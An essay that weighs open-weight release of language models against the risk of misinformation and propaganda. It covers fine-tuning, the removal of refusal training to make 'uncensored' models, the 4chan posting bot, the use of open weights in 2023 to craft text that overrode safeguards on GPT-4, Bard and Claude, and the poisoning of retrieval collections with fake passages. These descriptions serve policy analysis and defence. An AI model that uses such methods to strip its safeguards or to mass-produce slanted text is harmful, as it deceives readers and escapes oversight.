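# Misinformation from fine-tuned language models, and the question of open release

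## Language models, fine-tuning and open release

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. It could continue many openings for a page or more in coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and abusive or faked posts on social media. OpenAI first published a much smaller version, then larger ones in steps, and the full model in November. By then its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. OpenAI reported with the final release that these models could produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist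 Islamism and anarchism.

OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model that others could retrain for purposes the company could neither see nor stop. Developers still face that decision, with much better models. Evaluating it requires some understanding of how these models learn to write and what a developer gives away by releasing one.

### How a model learns to write, and how people change it

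Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening "The 1969 moon landing was", a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "a" 20 percent, "the" 12 percent, "broadcast" 4 percent and "faked" 1 percent. The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the longer text. To write an essay, the program repeats this step a thousand times or more.

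The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a computer goes through an enormous collection of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. For GPT-2, the collection was 8 million web pages, which OpenAI gathered by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. This procedure doesn't check whether a page is true. If most pages treat the moon landing as real and some call it a hoax, the weights come to reflect both, roughly in proportion to how often each appears. OpenAI found that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in its data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or esoteric ones.

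Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Training on several thousand posts from a moon-hoax forum might raise the model's probability for the word "faked" from 1 percent to 40 percent. The model would also pick up the forum's tone, its favourite pieces of evidence and its way of dismissing doubters. A curated corpus is a collection of documents selected for their viewpoint, subject or style, and fine-tuning works the same way whatever the corpus contains. OpenAI gave a harmless example in 2019, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that users could request a review by star rating and product category. Fine-tuning needs far less text and computing than pretraining because the weights already encode grammar and the usual structure of an argument.

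Developers also use a form of fine-tuning to make models refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, they pair such requests with replies that decline, and train the model until declining becomes the most probable reply. A commercial chatbot will therefore usually refuse to write a leaflet accusing an ethnic group of poisoning the water supply. But the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who has the weights can remove it through further training, much as the developer added it. People call the result an uncensored model.

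Prompting does not change the model's weights. An instruction such as "write as someone who believes the landing was a hoax" changes only the text that the model continues. It makes "faked" more likely in that reply, but the next conversation starts from the original probabilities.

How much a propagandist can get from prompting alone depends on the model. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) compared GPT-2 with GPT-3. GPT-2 had needed hours of fine-tuning on a large set of manifestos. Everything it then wrote sounded like a manifesto, and a model trained for one ideology could not easily switch to another. With GPT-3, they pasted a few tweets or forum posts into the prompt, and the model produced more text of the same kind.

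That finding makes fine-tuning a somewhat less important source of the danger. A strong model will write slanted text from a prompt alone, if it complies. But GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, behind safeguards that McGuffie and Newhouse thought strong, and they worried more about copies that somebody might run without safeguards. With current models, fine-tuning probably matters most for removing refusals and for training the model to write in a particular voice, so that the operator need not prompt for it each time.

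### Degrees of access

Who can do any of this depends on how the developer releases the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of release, from fully closed, where outsiders cannot use the model at all, to fully open. Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. They also pointed out that people use "open source" loosely, both for models with downloadable weights and for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. The examples in the table below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses a similar scale.

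| Degree of access | Who can change the model | Who can see its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app (Midjourney v7) | The provider; users only write prompts | The provider | The provider, for one user or for everyone |
| Programming interface (Claude 4) | The provider; customers write prompts and build software around the model | The provider; customers see what their own users do | The provider |
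| Hosted fine-tuning (GPT-5) | The provider, and customers within the limits it sets | The provider, which also receives the training texts | The provider |
| Downloadable weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once others hold copies |
| Full release with data and code | Anyone with suitable hardware, including changes to the pretraining itself | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once others hold copies |

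The main division is between the third and fourth rows. In the first three, the model is hosted, meaning its weights never leave the provider's computers. Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as letting the developer enforce its policies on use, monitor what happens and revoke access. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers shift the model towards a corpus of their own, but they have to upload the corpus first. The provider can therefore inspect it, though not necessarily well, and can shut down the tuned version.

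An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. GPT-2 eventually became one when OpenAI published the full model's weights and code, though only a subset of its training text. Customers have ordinary reasons to want such a model. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo, it mentioned running the model on one's own hardware and customising it with one's own data, and a propagandist needs the freedom to do both.

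A developer can move a model from hosted access to open release within days. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its app and programming interface on 23 October 2026, and promised in the announcement to release the full weights by 4 November. Until the weights came out, Moonshot could have closed an abusive account or taken the model offline. Those measures now affect only the copies on its own machines.

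The table slightly overstates how unrestricted and how easy to use open weights are. Some developers attach a licence that restricts use, which gives them grounds for complaint against a person they can identify but doesn't disable that person's copy of the model. Many users also access open-weight models through hosting companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested some through the hosts Fireworks and Together. A host can monitor its customers and cut them off, though they may then go to another host.

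Hardware is the other limit. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning which components a developer makes available, from access, meaning whether people have the computing power and skill to use them. Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the "3T" class, meaning about three trillion weights, which is too many for any ordinary home computer to hold. But smaller models catch up fairly fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best performance of the day within a year or less. So hardware delays private individuals but hardly slows a government or a well-funded group.

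### Misinformation, disinformation, propaganda and hateful text

People who discuss these models often conflate different kinds of harmful writing. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its author intended. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. The same article can be disinformation when a paid troll posts it and only misinformation when a believer forwards it to family. Nobody can tell which it is by studying the model that wrote it, because the difference depends on what the people spreading it know and want.

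Propaganda is content made to advance a cause, and it may be true, false or a mixture. Hateful text attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Much of it consists of insults and threats, which can't be fact-checked. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway an audience, often with its sponsor hidden, and it can draw on all of these.

Propaganda can mislead without containing a false sentence. A website could report every burglary by an immigrant in a city, with correct names, dates and court records, and never report a burglary by anyone else. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but readers would come away with a badly wrong idea of who commits burglaries. A model fine-tuned on that site would pick up the slant. An editor could then give it genuine court records to produce more articles that were accurate but misleading, and a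 safeguard that looks for false statements would pass them all.

Fine-tuned models also produce many false statements, because training rewards them for matching the corpus, which may be full of them. But a truthfulness test measures only part of what worries people about this use.

### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best hosted models by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December by looking back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a single index of general ability. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, then two days old and the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading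 hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

For earlier releases, Raschka counts lags ranging from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024, to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, with no steady trend towards zero. Epoch AI similarly estimates an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months over the first part of 2026. These figures compare publicly available models, so the true lag may be longer if companies reached the same scores earlier in private.

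An average also hides much variation. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that when the model first appeared, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In Amazon's comparison, it beat Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but scored 35.7 percent on a science test against Astra's 67.9. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

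None of these tests measures how well a model writes propaganda, and a lag of three or six months probably matters little for that purpose. The Middlebury researchers got GPT-2 to produce extremist text. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, scores about 126, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. Open models are already more than capable enough for someone who wants fluent, slanted prose, and a developer that withholds its next model cannot take back the copies already released. It is harder to say what a new release would add, and this question is a large part of the disagreement between the three main views on release.

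Some argue that developers should withhold the weights of their most capable models because nobody can recall a published model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. Others want developers to publish their models, expecting the public to gain more from studying and adapting them than it loses to misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* took this side in the GPT-2 dispute. Supporters of staged or conditional release would decide model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing a model openly only if there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate its risks.

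## The case for withholding capable models

People who want developers to keep back the weights of capable models have several worries, and propaganda is only one of them. Their argument about propaganda runs roughly like this:

1. Fine-tuning turns a general-purpose writer into a dedicated propagandist.
2. This costs very little compared with paying people to write.
3. Once the weights are public, the developer has no logs of what people do with them, can't ban anyone and can't make anyone install an update.
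4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. Models keep improving, so each release hands propagandists a better tool than the last.

If all five hold, a developer that publishes a capable model permanently equips propagandists and keeps no means of responding, so it should withhold the weights, at least for now. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues expect that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once society has better defences.

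### What propagandists gain

Most of the detail behind the first two premises comes from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). The authors worked at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and they drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 specialists in AI and disinformation. They call their task inherently speculative. They organised it using a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind an influence operation, their behaviour and the content they spread.

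Supporters of withholding capable models expect open release to lead more people to spread misinformation, because cost is one of the barriers. In 2022 a single researcher fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from the message board 4chan, then used it to post there more than 30,000 times in three days. Supporters also expect more work for the marketing and public relations firms that already run campaigns for political clients.

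With a capable language model, operators of misinformation campaigns could test many more versions of a message on one platform before spreading the best ones elsewhere. They could tailor an article to readers of each combination of age, region and politics, which would be too much work for any team of human writers. They could also run chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

Language models could help propagandists avoid detection, partly by changing the content they post. Investigators often find fake accounts because the accounts post identical text. Longer articles have also exposed operations. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists began to plagiarise one another until an editor elsewhere noticed. People linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for its fake social media accounts,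 later hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for, and some of them looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model can write a new article in seconds, so propagandists who use one have less need to copy text or hire writers who might expose them.

For the second premise, Goldstein and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let *w* be an operator's hourly wage, *H* the number of posts the operator can write in an hour, *R* the number of machine-written drafts the operator can check in an hour, and *p* the share of drafts that are good enough to use. A human-written post costs *w/H*. A machine-written one costs *w/(R × p)* in checking time, plus the cost of running the model, which can be negligible when somebody else has paid for the training. Leaving that cost out, the model is cheaper whenever

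*R/H > 1/p*.

Suppose an operator earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts in that time, so each post costs $2. If the same person can check 100 model-written drafts an hour and keeps one in five, each usable post costs $1. One in five is a low success rate for a current model, so the real saving is probably much larger.

The cost calculation is convincing, but it applies almost as well to hosted models as to open ones. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running the largest Llama 2 model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt, and a provider could charge several times that without changing the result much. Cheap text is therefore a reason to worry about language models in general, and the case against publishing weights depends on the other premises.

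*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes most of the risk from the largest open-weight models to well-funded actors, who can afford to run and fine-tune them. But the best-funded propagandists are governments, and some of them could train their own models. Withholding weights would therefore seem to hinder most the actors who can afford to run and fine-tune a large model but not to train one, such as political consultancies, rich individuals and small states.

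### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can hinder propagandists in many ways. It can ask customers what they want the model for, limit how much text each customer generates, and investigate accounts that send unusually many requests. It can also store the model's outputs, so that a social media platform that finds a batch of suspicious posts can ask whether the model wrote them and for whom.

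When the company publishes the weights, it loses all of this, along with any dependable way of labelling machine-written text. A host can add a watermark or other marker to its model's output, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people can run an open-weight model without that step and can remove markers built into the weights themselves. Users can also train away refusals. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay, adds that many developers of open models include few significant guardrails in the first place.

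Open release also makes it harder to fix a model through updates, which is a less obvious loss. Seger and colleagues doubt that openness will improve AI models as it has improved ordinary software, where outsiders find flaws and the developer sends out a fix. People who run a web server want the patch because the flaw endangers them, but a safety patch for a language model usually removes a capability, so the users it is aimed at have good reason to keep the old version. Fixes for models are also less effective, because nobody can point to the faulty line in a set of weights and some harms call for changes in society rather than in the model. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing software does.

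The premise that release is irreversible is probably the best supported of the five. Weights are files, so anyone who has them can copy them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked onto the public internet within about a week. A deliberate release spreads copies much more widely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. If OpenAI discovered a serious problem with that model, it could publish a warning and a better model, but the old copies would still work.

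A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next year, after people have lost a year of use, but a developer can't recall a model it wrongly published. This difference should count for more when the developer is less certain about the harm. It doesn't show that the harm is likely, though, and taken alone it would count against publishing almost anything.

The lack of widespread catastrophic misuse after years of open releases is some evidence that the models already in circulation are safe, but much weaker evidence about a model that can do things they can't. *Beyond the Binary* warns against mistaking this lack of misuse for evidence of safety, which seems slightly too strong.

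### Whether each release makes propaganda worse

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend when applied to propaganda, though it is sound enough in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable compared with what was already available. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5 percent, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor, but the risk would end up 63 percent higher.

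Goldstein and colleagues were unsure whether a better model would produce more effective propaganda. They thought that useful abilities, such as persuading someone over a long conversation, might appear as a side effect of ordinary progress in models not designed for propaganda. They also thought that returns might diminish. Many operations flood people with short posts, and models could already write a convincing tweet in 2022, so these operations gain little from a more capable model. Better models are more likely to help operations that use chatbots to hold long personal conversations, where there is more room to improve.

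### Which defences depend on controlling access

Withholding models would matter less if other defences worked just as well once the weights were public. Goldstein and colleagues surveyed fourteen possible measures across four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and forming beliefs after reading that output. The last column below shows which measures still work when anyone can have a copy of the model.

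| Stage | Measure | Does it need control over access? |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Make the model's output detectable; make the model stick closer to facts | Partly: whoever holds a copy can train these properties away |
| Building | Seed the internet with traceable training data; restrict data collection; control AI chips | No, but these affect only models not yet built |
| Access | Restrict use; agree norms on release; protect models from theft | Yes |
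| Spreading | Have platforms and AI providers identify machine-written posts together | Yes, to trace a post to a customer |
| Spreading | Attach records of origin to content | Partly: a host can label its output, but the user of a private copy need not |
| Spreading | Require proof that a poster is human; protect public consultations from fake comments | No |
| Belief | Teach media literacy; give readers AI tools for checking claims | No |

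Half of the measures don't depend on access, which weakens the case for withholding, but those seven vary in how useful they are. Nobody knows whether traceable data would work for text. Chip controls affect many other industries. Determined operators can pay people to pass tests that check whether a user is human. Media literacy also works against human propagandists, although campaigns that focus on fake accounts may teach people to dismiss anyone they disagree with as a bot.

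Goldstein and colleagues suspect that making models more truthful might help skilled propagandists, who could find an accurate model more useful than one that often makes false statements.

They endorse no single measure and expect society to need several together. The access measures are attractive because they act before the text exists. By the time a platform is looking for fake accounts, the operator has already produced the posts and can easily produce more.

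### What might replace open release

Most people who argue for withholding capable models still see some value in openness. Seger and colleagues say that it has done more good than harm to date, and they look for safer ways to get three of its benefits.

Proponents of withholding capable models suggest other ways to get three benefits of open release. The first is outside scrutiny. Developers could give independent auditors access before release, or pay members of the public to report failures. An early OpenAI trial of public reporting offered $20,000 in prizes and drew over 1,500 submissions, though few contained anything new to the company. The second benefit is faster research. Developers could let only vetted groups download a model, or build special interfaces that let trusted researchers fine-tune it more freely than ordinary customers can. The third is spreading control over AI beyond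 a few companies. For this, proponents favor regulation, citizens' assemblies and elected oversight boards, arguing that downloading a model gives the public little say in how companies develop the next one.

They concede that these substitutes don't replace everything open release offers. Research into a model's inner workings needs nearly complete access to the weights. A developer that chooses its own auditors may choose friendly ones, and vetted downloads can leak, as LLaMA's did. Some uses have no substitute. For example, a newspaper that wants to analyse leaked documents without showing them to any outside company needs a model on its own machines. The alternatives look fairly good for studying models but rather poor for using them independently.

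### Propaganda compared with weapons and hacking

Seger and colleagues name persuasion as a reason to withhold a model. Their examples of models that may be too dangerous to publish are those that materially help with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or allow "highly-effective manipulation and persuasion". They do not claim that any model of 2023 was already that dangerous.

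Several prominent critics of open weights now emphasize dangers other than misinformation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in November 2026 that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he was referring to the creation of biological weapons. In its statement on open weights, Anthropic likewise cites cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, but it doubts that banning US businesses from using such models would help. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insists he never called for a ban. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, however, does list machine-written disinformation among the misuses that open release makes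 worse.

There are good reasons to find the weapons argument stronger. A biological attack could need to succeed only once, whereas a propaganda campaign has to reach and persuade many people, who can also hear opposing views. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. Influence operations, by contrast, can still succeed without AI, as they did before it.

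Open models already write fluent propaganda, so withholding the next one protects little. For weapons, by contrast, the next model might be the first to give a novice decisive help, though even there the gap between open and closed models may be small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, and the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed one.

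A person can therefore consistently support withholding a model because of the information it can provide about viruses, while thinking that propaganda alone would not justify doing so. Citing propaganda to support a policy that really rests on biological risk makes the case for the policy look weaker than it is.

### Misuse of hosted models

Propagandists use closed models too, which is an objection to withholding models. Seger and colleagues accept this and say that open release is not to blame for the malicious use of AI. The usual reply is that a provider can see misuse of a hosted model and cut it off. Amodei has said that AI companies know people try to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks because the attempts show up in their usage data. Providers also ban accounts that they catch running influence operations. Nobody collects comparable records for copies running on private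 machines.

The reply is partly right, but a provider sees only requests and has to guess their purpose. A marketing firm that asks for forty versions of a post about immigration may have an honest client or a hidden one, and it will probably get access either way because most of its work is legitimate. Operators can also reword the output before posting it, which makes it harder to trace.

Open weights can also weaken the safeguards on hosted models. Seger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers used the weights of open models to develop text that overrode those models' safeguards. The researchers found that the same text worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

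The larger difficulty is that a banned operator can switch to an open model. Goldstein and colleagues describe access restrictions as a collective action problem, because they work only if enough developers adopt them and each developer has a commercial reason not to. Their estimate of what restrictions would achieve assumes that no comparable open model exists, but such models do exist for writing propaganda. A single company that withholds its weights therefore mainly protects its own ability to notice misuse of its model and respond. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the government should review open-weight models, and objects that its voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out, including the Chinese ones that many American companies use.

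## The case for releasing them openly

People who want to withhold weights see the banned propagandist's switch to an open model as a weakness in the safeguards against misinformation. Supporters of open release argue that if the propagandist already has a good enough model, publishing one more changes little, and everybody else gains from having it. Their case therefore depends on showing that a release adds little harm and does a fair amount of good.

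### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the first claim its standard form. The 25 authors were mostly academics, though some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They asked how much harm open models add to what people could already do with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They call this addition the marginal risk:

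*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. An example with invented numbers shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose 100 propaganda campaigns use a newly published model in its first year and each does 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. The table shows what the operators of those campaigns would have done if the developer had kept the weights private.

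| Without the release, operators would | Campaigns | Harm per campaign | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an older open model | 90 | 9.8 | 882 |
| Use a hosted model or hire writers | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| Give up | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All operators | 100 | | 954 |

The release adds 46 units of harm, less than 5 percent of the harm that people do with the model. In a second hypothetical case, no comparable open model exists. Without the release, 70 operators would have given up, and the other 30 would have hired writers and done 9 units of harm each. That makes 270 units without the release, so the release adds 730. Someone who counted only the campaigns using the new model would find 1,000 units of harm in both cases.

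Critics of open release who document what people do with a model also need to estimate what those people would have done without it. Supporters need to show that substitutes exist, that they are nearly as good, and that few operators would quit without the new model.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing how much risk the open release of a model adds. The steps could be applied to a hypothetical consultancy that a client has secretly hired to turn voters against a carbon tax.

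1. **Identify the threat.** "Disinformation" is too vague. The analyst has to say who is acting, with what resources and by what method, such as a consultancy with a staff of ten running 500 fake accounts.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** How many such campaigns already run without open models, and how much do they achieve?
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Platforms remove fake accounts, and journalists sometimes expose the client.
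4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Does an open model get the consultancy past those defences? If the platform removes the accounts because they all behave alike, better prose doesn't save them.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** The platform might improve its tests for bots, or use language models to look for coordinated posts.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A conclusion might depend, for instance, on how quickly models get cheaper to run.

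Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. The study on disinformation was a 2023 cost analysis by Musser. They thought it identified the threat clearly and stated its assumptions well. Musser also compared the cost of evading monitoring on closed models with the cost of using open ones. But he showed only that models make text cheaper to produce. He did not assess how well existing defences work, how much demand there is for the extra text, whether it influences anyone, or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that distribution costs far more than writing, because operators have to maintain accounts and keep platforms from noticing them.

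The method doesn't always support release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made such pictures much easier for amateurs to produce and good defences were hard to find. They found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws.

They say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't demonstrate added risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in 2026, still describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

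Much of the dispute is about what to do while the evidence is missing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The essay still accepts mandatory outside testing before release. Opponents of this view put the burden of proof on developers, because developers can't take a release back. The six-step framework can't settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

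### Whether propagandists are short of text

The invented example assumed 10 units of harm per campaign. Some researchers think the true figure is small whichever model the operator uses, because writing was never the hard part of a campaign. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* against the common fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. They were writing about generative AI in general, but if they are right, both numbers in the subtraction are smaller.

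More misinformation would matter only if people wanted more of it than they can find. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of very active users does most of the reading, and they are more likely to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. People also have limited attention, so an operator who publishes ten times as many articles doesn't get ten times as many readers.

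Even if AI made misinformation more convincing, most people would rarely see it. Forgers have been able to make convincing images with Photoshop for decades, and reliable news outlets can use AI too. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain the advantage.

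A model can write a tailored message for every voter in a city, but the operator still has to get each message to the right person, and the model doesn't make advertising space any cheaper. Simon and Altay (2025) note in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that campaigners spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election. That money paid for access to an audience, so free copywriting would have saved very little of it.

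Simon and Altay looked back at the 2024 elections and found that the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not appear. They call reaching people "the main bottleneck". They also reject the idea that machine-written text could do damage simply by flooding the internet, because most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. They concede that AI text could have more influence where little other information is available, for example when someone searches for an obscure local candidate and finds only three pages.

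The argument is strong against the idea that a model could change an election by mass-producing articles, but weaker against other concerns. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. They also set aside chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, which they considered speculative in 2023. Goldstein and colleagues thought that better models would help propagandists most in long personal conversations of this kind.

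Distribution also involves more writing than the argument implies. To keep 500 fake accounts believable, somebody has to write years of small talk about football and the weather, answer strangers and react to the news. Kapoor and colleagues count this upkeep as a distribution cost, but a language model can do much of it.

The bottleneck argument is about persuading the public, so it is no reason to worry less about hateful text used to harass people. A racist threat sent to a town councillor only has to reach her, and the sender can easily find her address.

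### What people gain from the weights

In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban, arguing that open models spread the economic gains from AI, let customers control their own data and help defenders. Many of them sell chips or computing services that open models need, or build products on the models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

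The benefit most relevant to misinformation is independent research. Outsiders can study a hosted model only through its answers, and the provider may retire it before anyone can repeat the experiment. With the weights, they can keep a fixed copy, examine its internal workings and remove safeguards that would interfere with a study. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated online communities and needed a model that would write toxic posts.

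In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained BART, a small open model, to rewrite Wikipedia passages so that they read naturally but contradicted the originals. They added the fakes to a million genuine passages and tested systems that answer questions by searching the collection. The best system gave exactly the right answer to 62 percent of questions with the clean collection, and to 48 percent after the researchers added both the machine-written fakes and others by paid human writers. When they aimed the fakes at the questions they planned to ask, the figure fell to 30 percent. They published their data and code so that others could work on defences.

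BART has about a quarter as many weights as GPT-2, so this experiment supports having some open models more than it supports publishing the newest one. Supporters would answer that defenders need to practise against the models attackers use. The same reasoning applies to detectors. Kapoor and colleagues cite Grover, a fake-news generator that its makers released as a defence.

The letter's signatories go further and suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees with much of the letter, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wants tests to settle the question. His doubt seems justified for propaganda. The letter's example of defence comes from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often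 repair it. A platform that uses an open model to predict next month's propaganda can improve its filters, but it can't remove its users' susceptibility to the propaganda that gets through.

Privacy is a more straightforward benefit. A hospital, like the newspaper with its leaked documents, can run an open model on its own machines, so it needn't rely on a provider's promise not to keep or misuse its records. AI Frontiers contrasts the "parchment guarantees" of closed services with technical ones.

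Open weights also help people whose languages large AI companies neglect. A university in a small country can fine-tune an existing model on local newspapers and parliamentary records for a tiny fraction of the cost of building one. The result could help local fact-checkers as easily as propagandists. According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. Those counts show roughly how much adaptation goes on, but not how many of the variants people use.

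There is less evidence on how open release affects market power. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on top of models, but not in computer chips, where a few suppliers dominate. They estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, more than most organisations could afford, so everyone else depends on a few rich developers continuing to give models away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect of open release on market concentration as a key evidence gap and says the effect could be negative.

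### Who decides what a model may say

Some supporters care more about speech than about costs or research. A company that hosts a model decides alone which requests the model refuses, and its decision applies to every user in every country. Kapoor and colleagues think that as people come to rely on models for news, advice and help with their writing, this control gives a few companies a kind of power that social media platforms already have. With open weights, other developers can change which requests the model refuses.

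The power to control what a model refuses is especially awkward for misinformation, because somebody has to decide what is false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed the virus behind Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, while investigations into the virus's origin were still under way. Anyone who had argued for the laboratory theory in March had good reason to call the policy censorship, whatever the truth about the virus. A chatbot trained to refuse the same claim would have declined to help both a crank writing a leaflet and a journalist setting out the evidence.

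Governments can also influence what a model will discuss. The Chinese state censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and R1, a model trained in China by the company DeepSeek, avoided the subject. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the American company Perplexity could fine-tune a version that discussed the massacre, which it released in February 2025. The same technique can produce an uncensored model for writing racist propaganda.

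Freedom from the provider's judgement is probably the benefit of open release that hosted access can least replace. A provider can offer researchers special accounts and promise its customers privacy, but it can't credibly offer them a way around its own decisions. However, this freedom is mainly available to people with the skill and money to retrain a model, and there is no way to reserve it for journalists.

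### Small risks that add up

Critics have a good reply to the marginal-risk argument. In the invented example, the release did little harm because 90 operators could have used an older open model instead. They had that model because an earlier developer had published it, perhaps after doing the same calculation.

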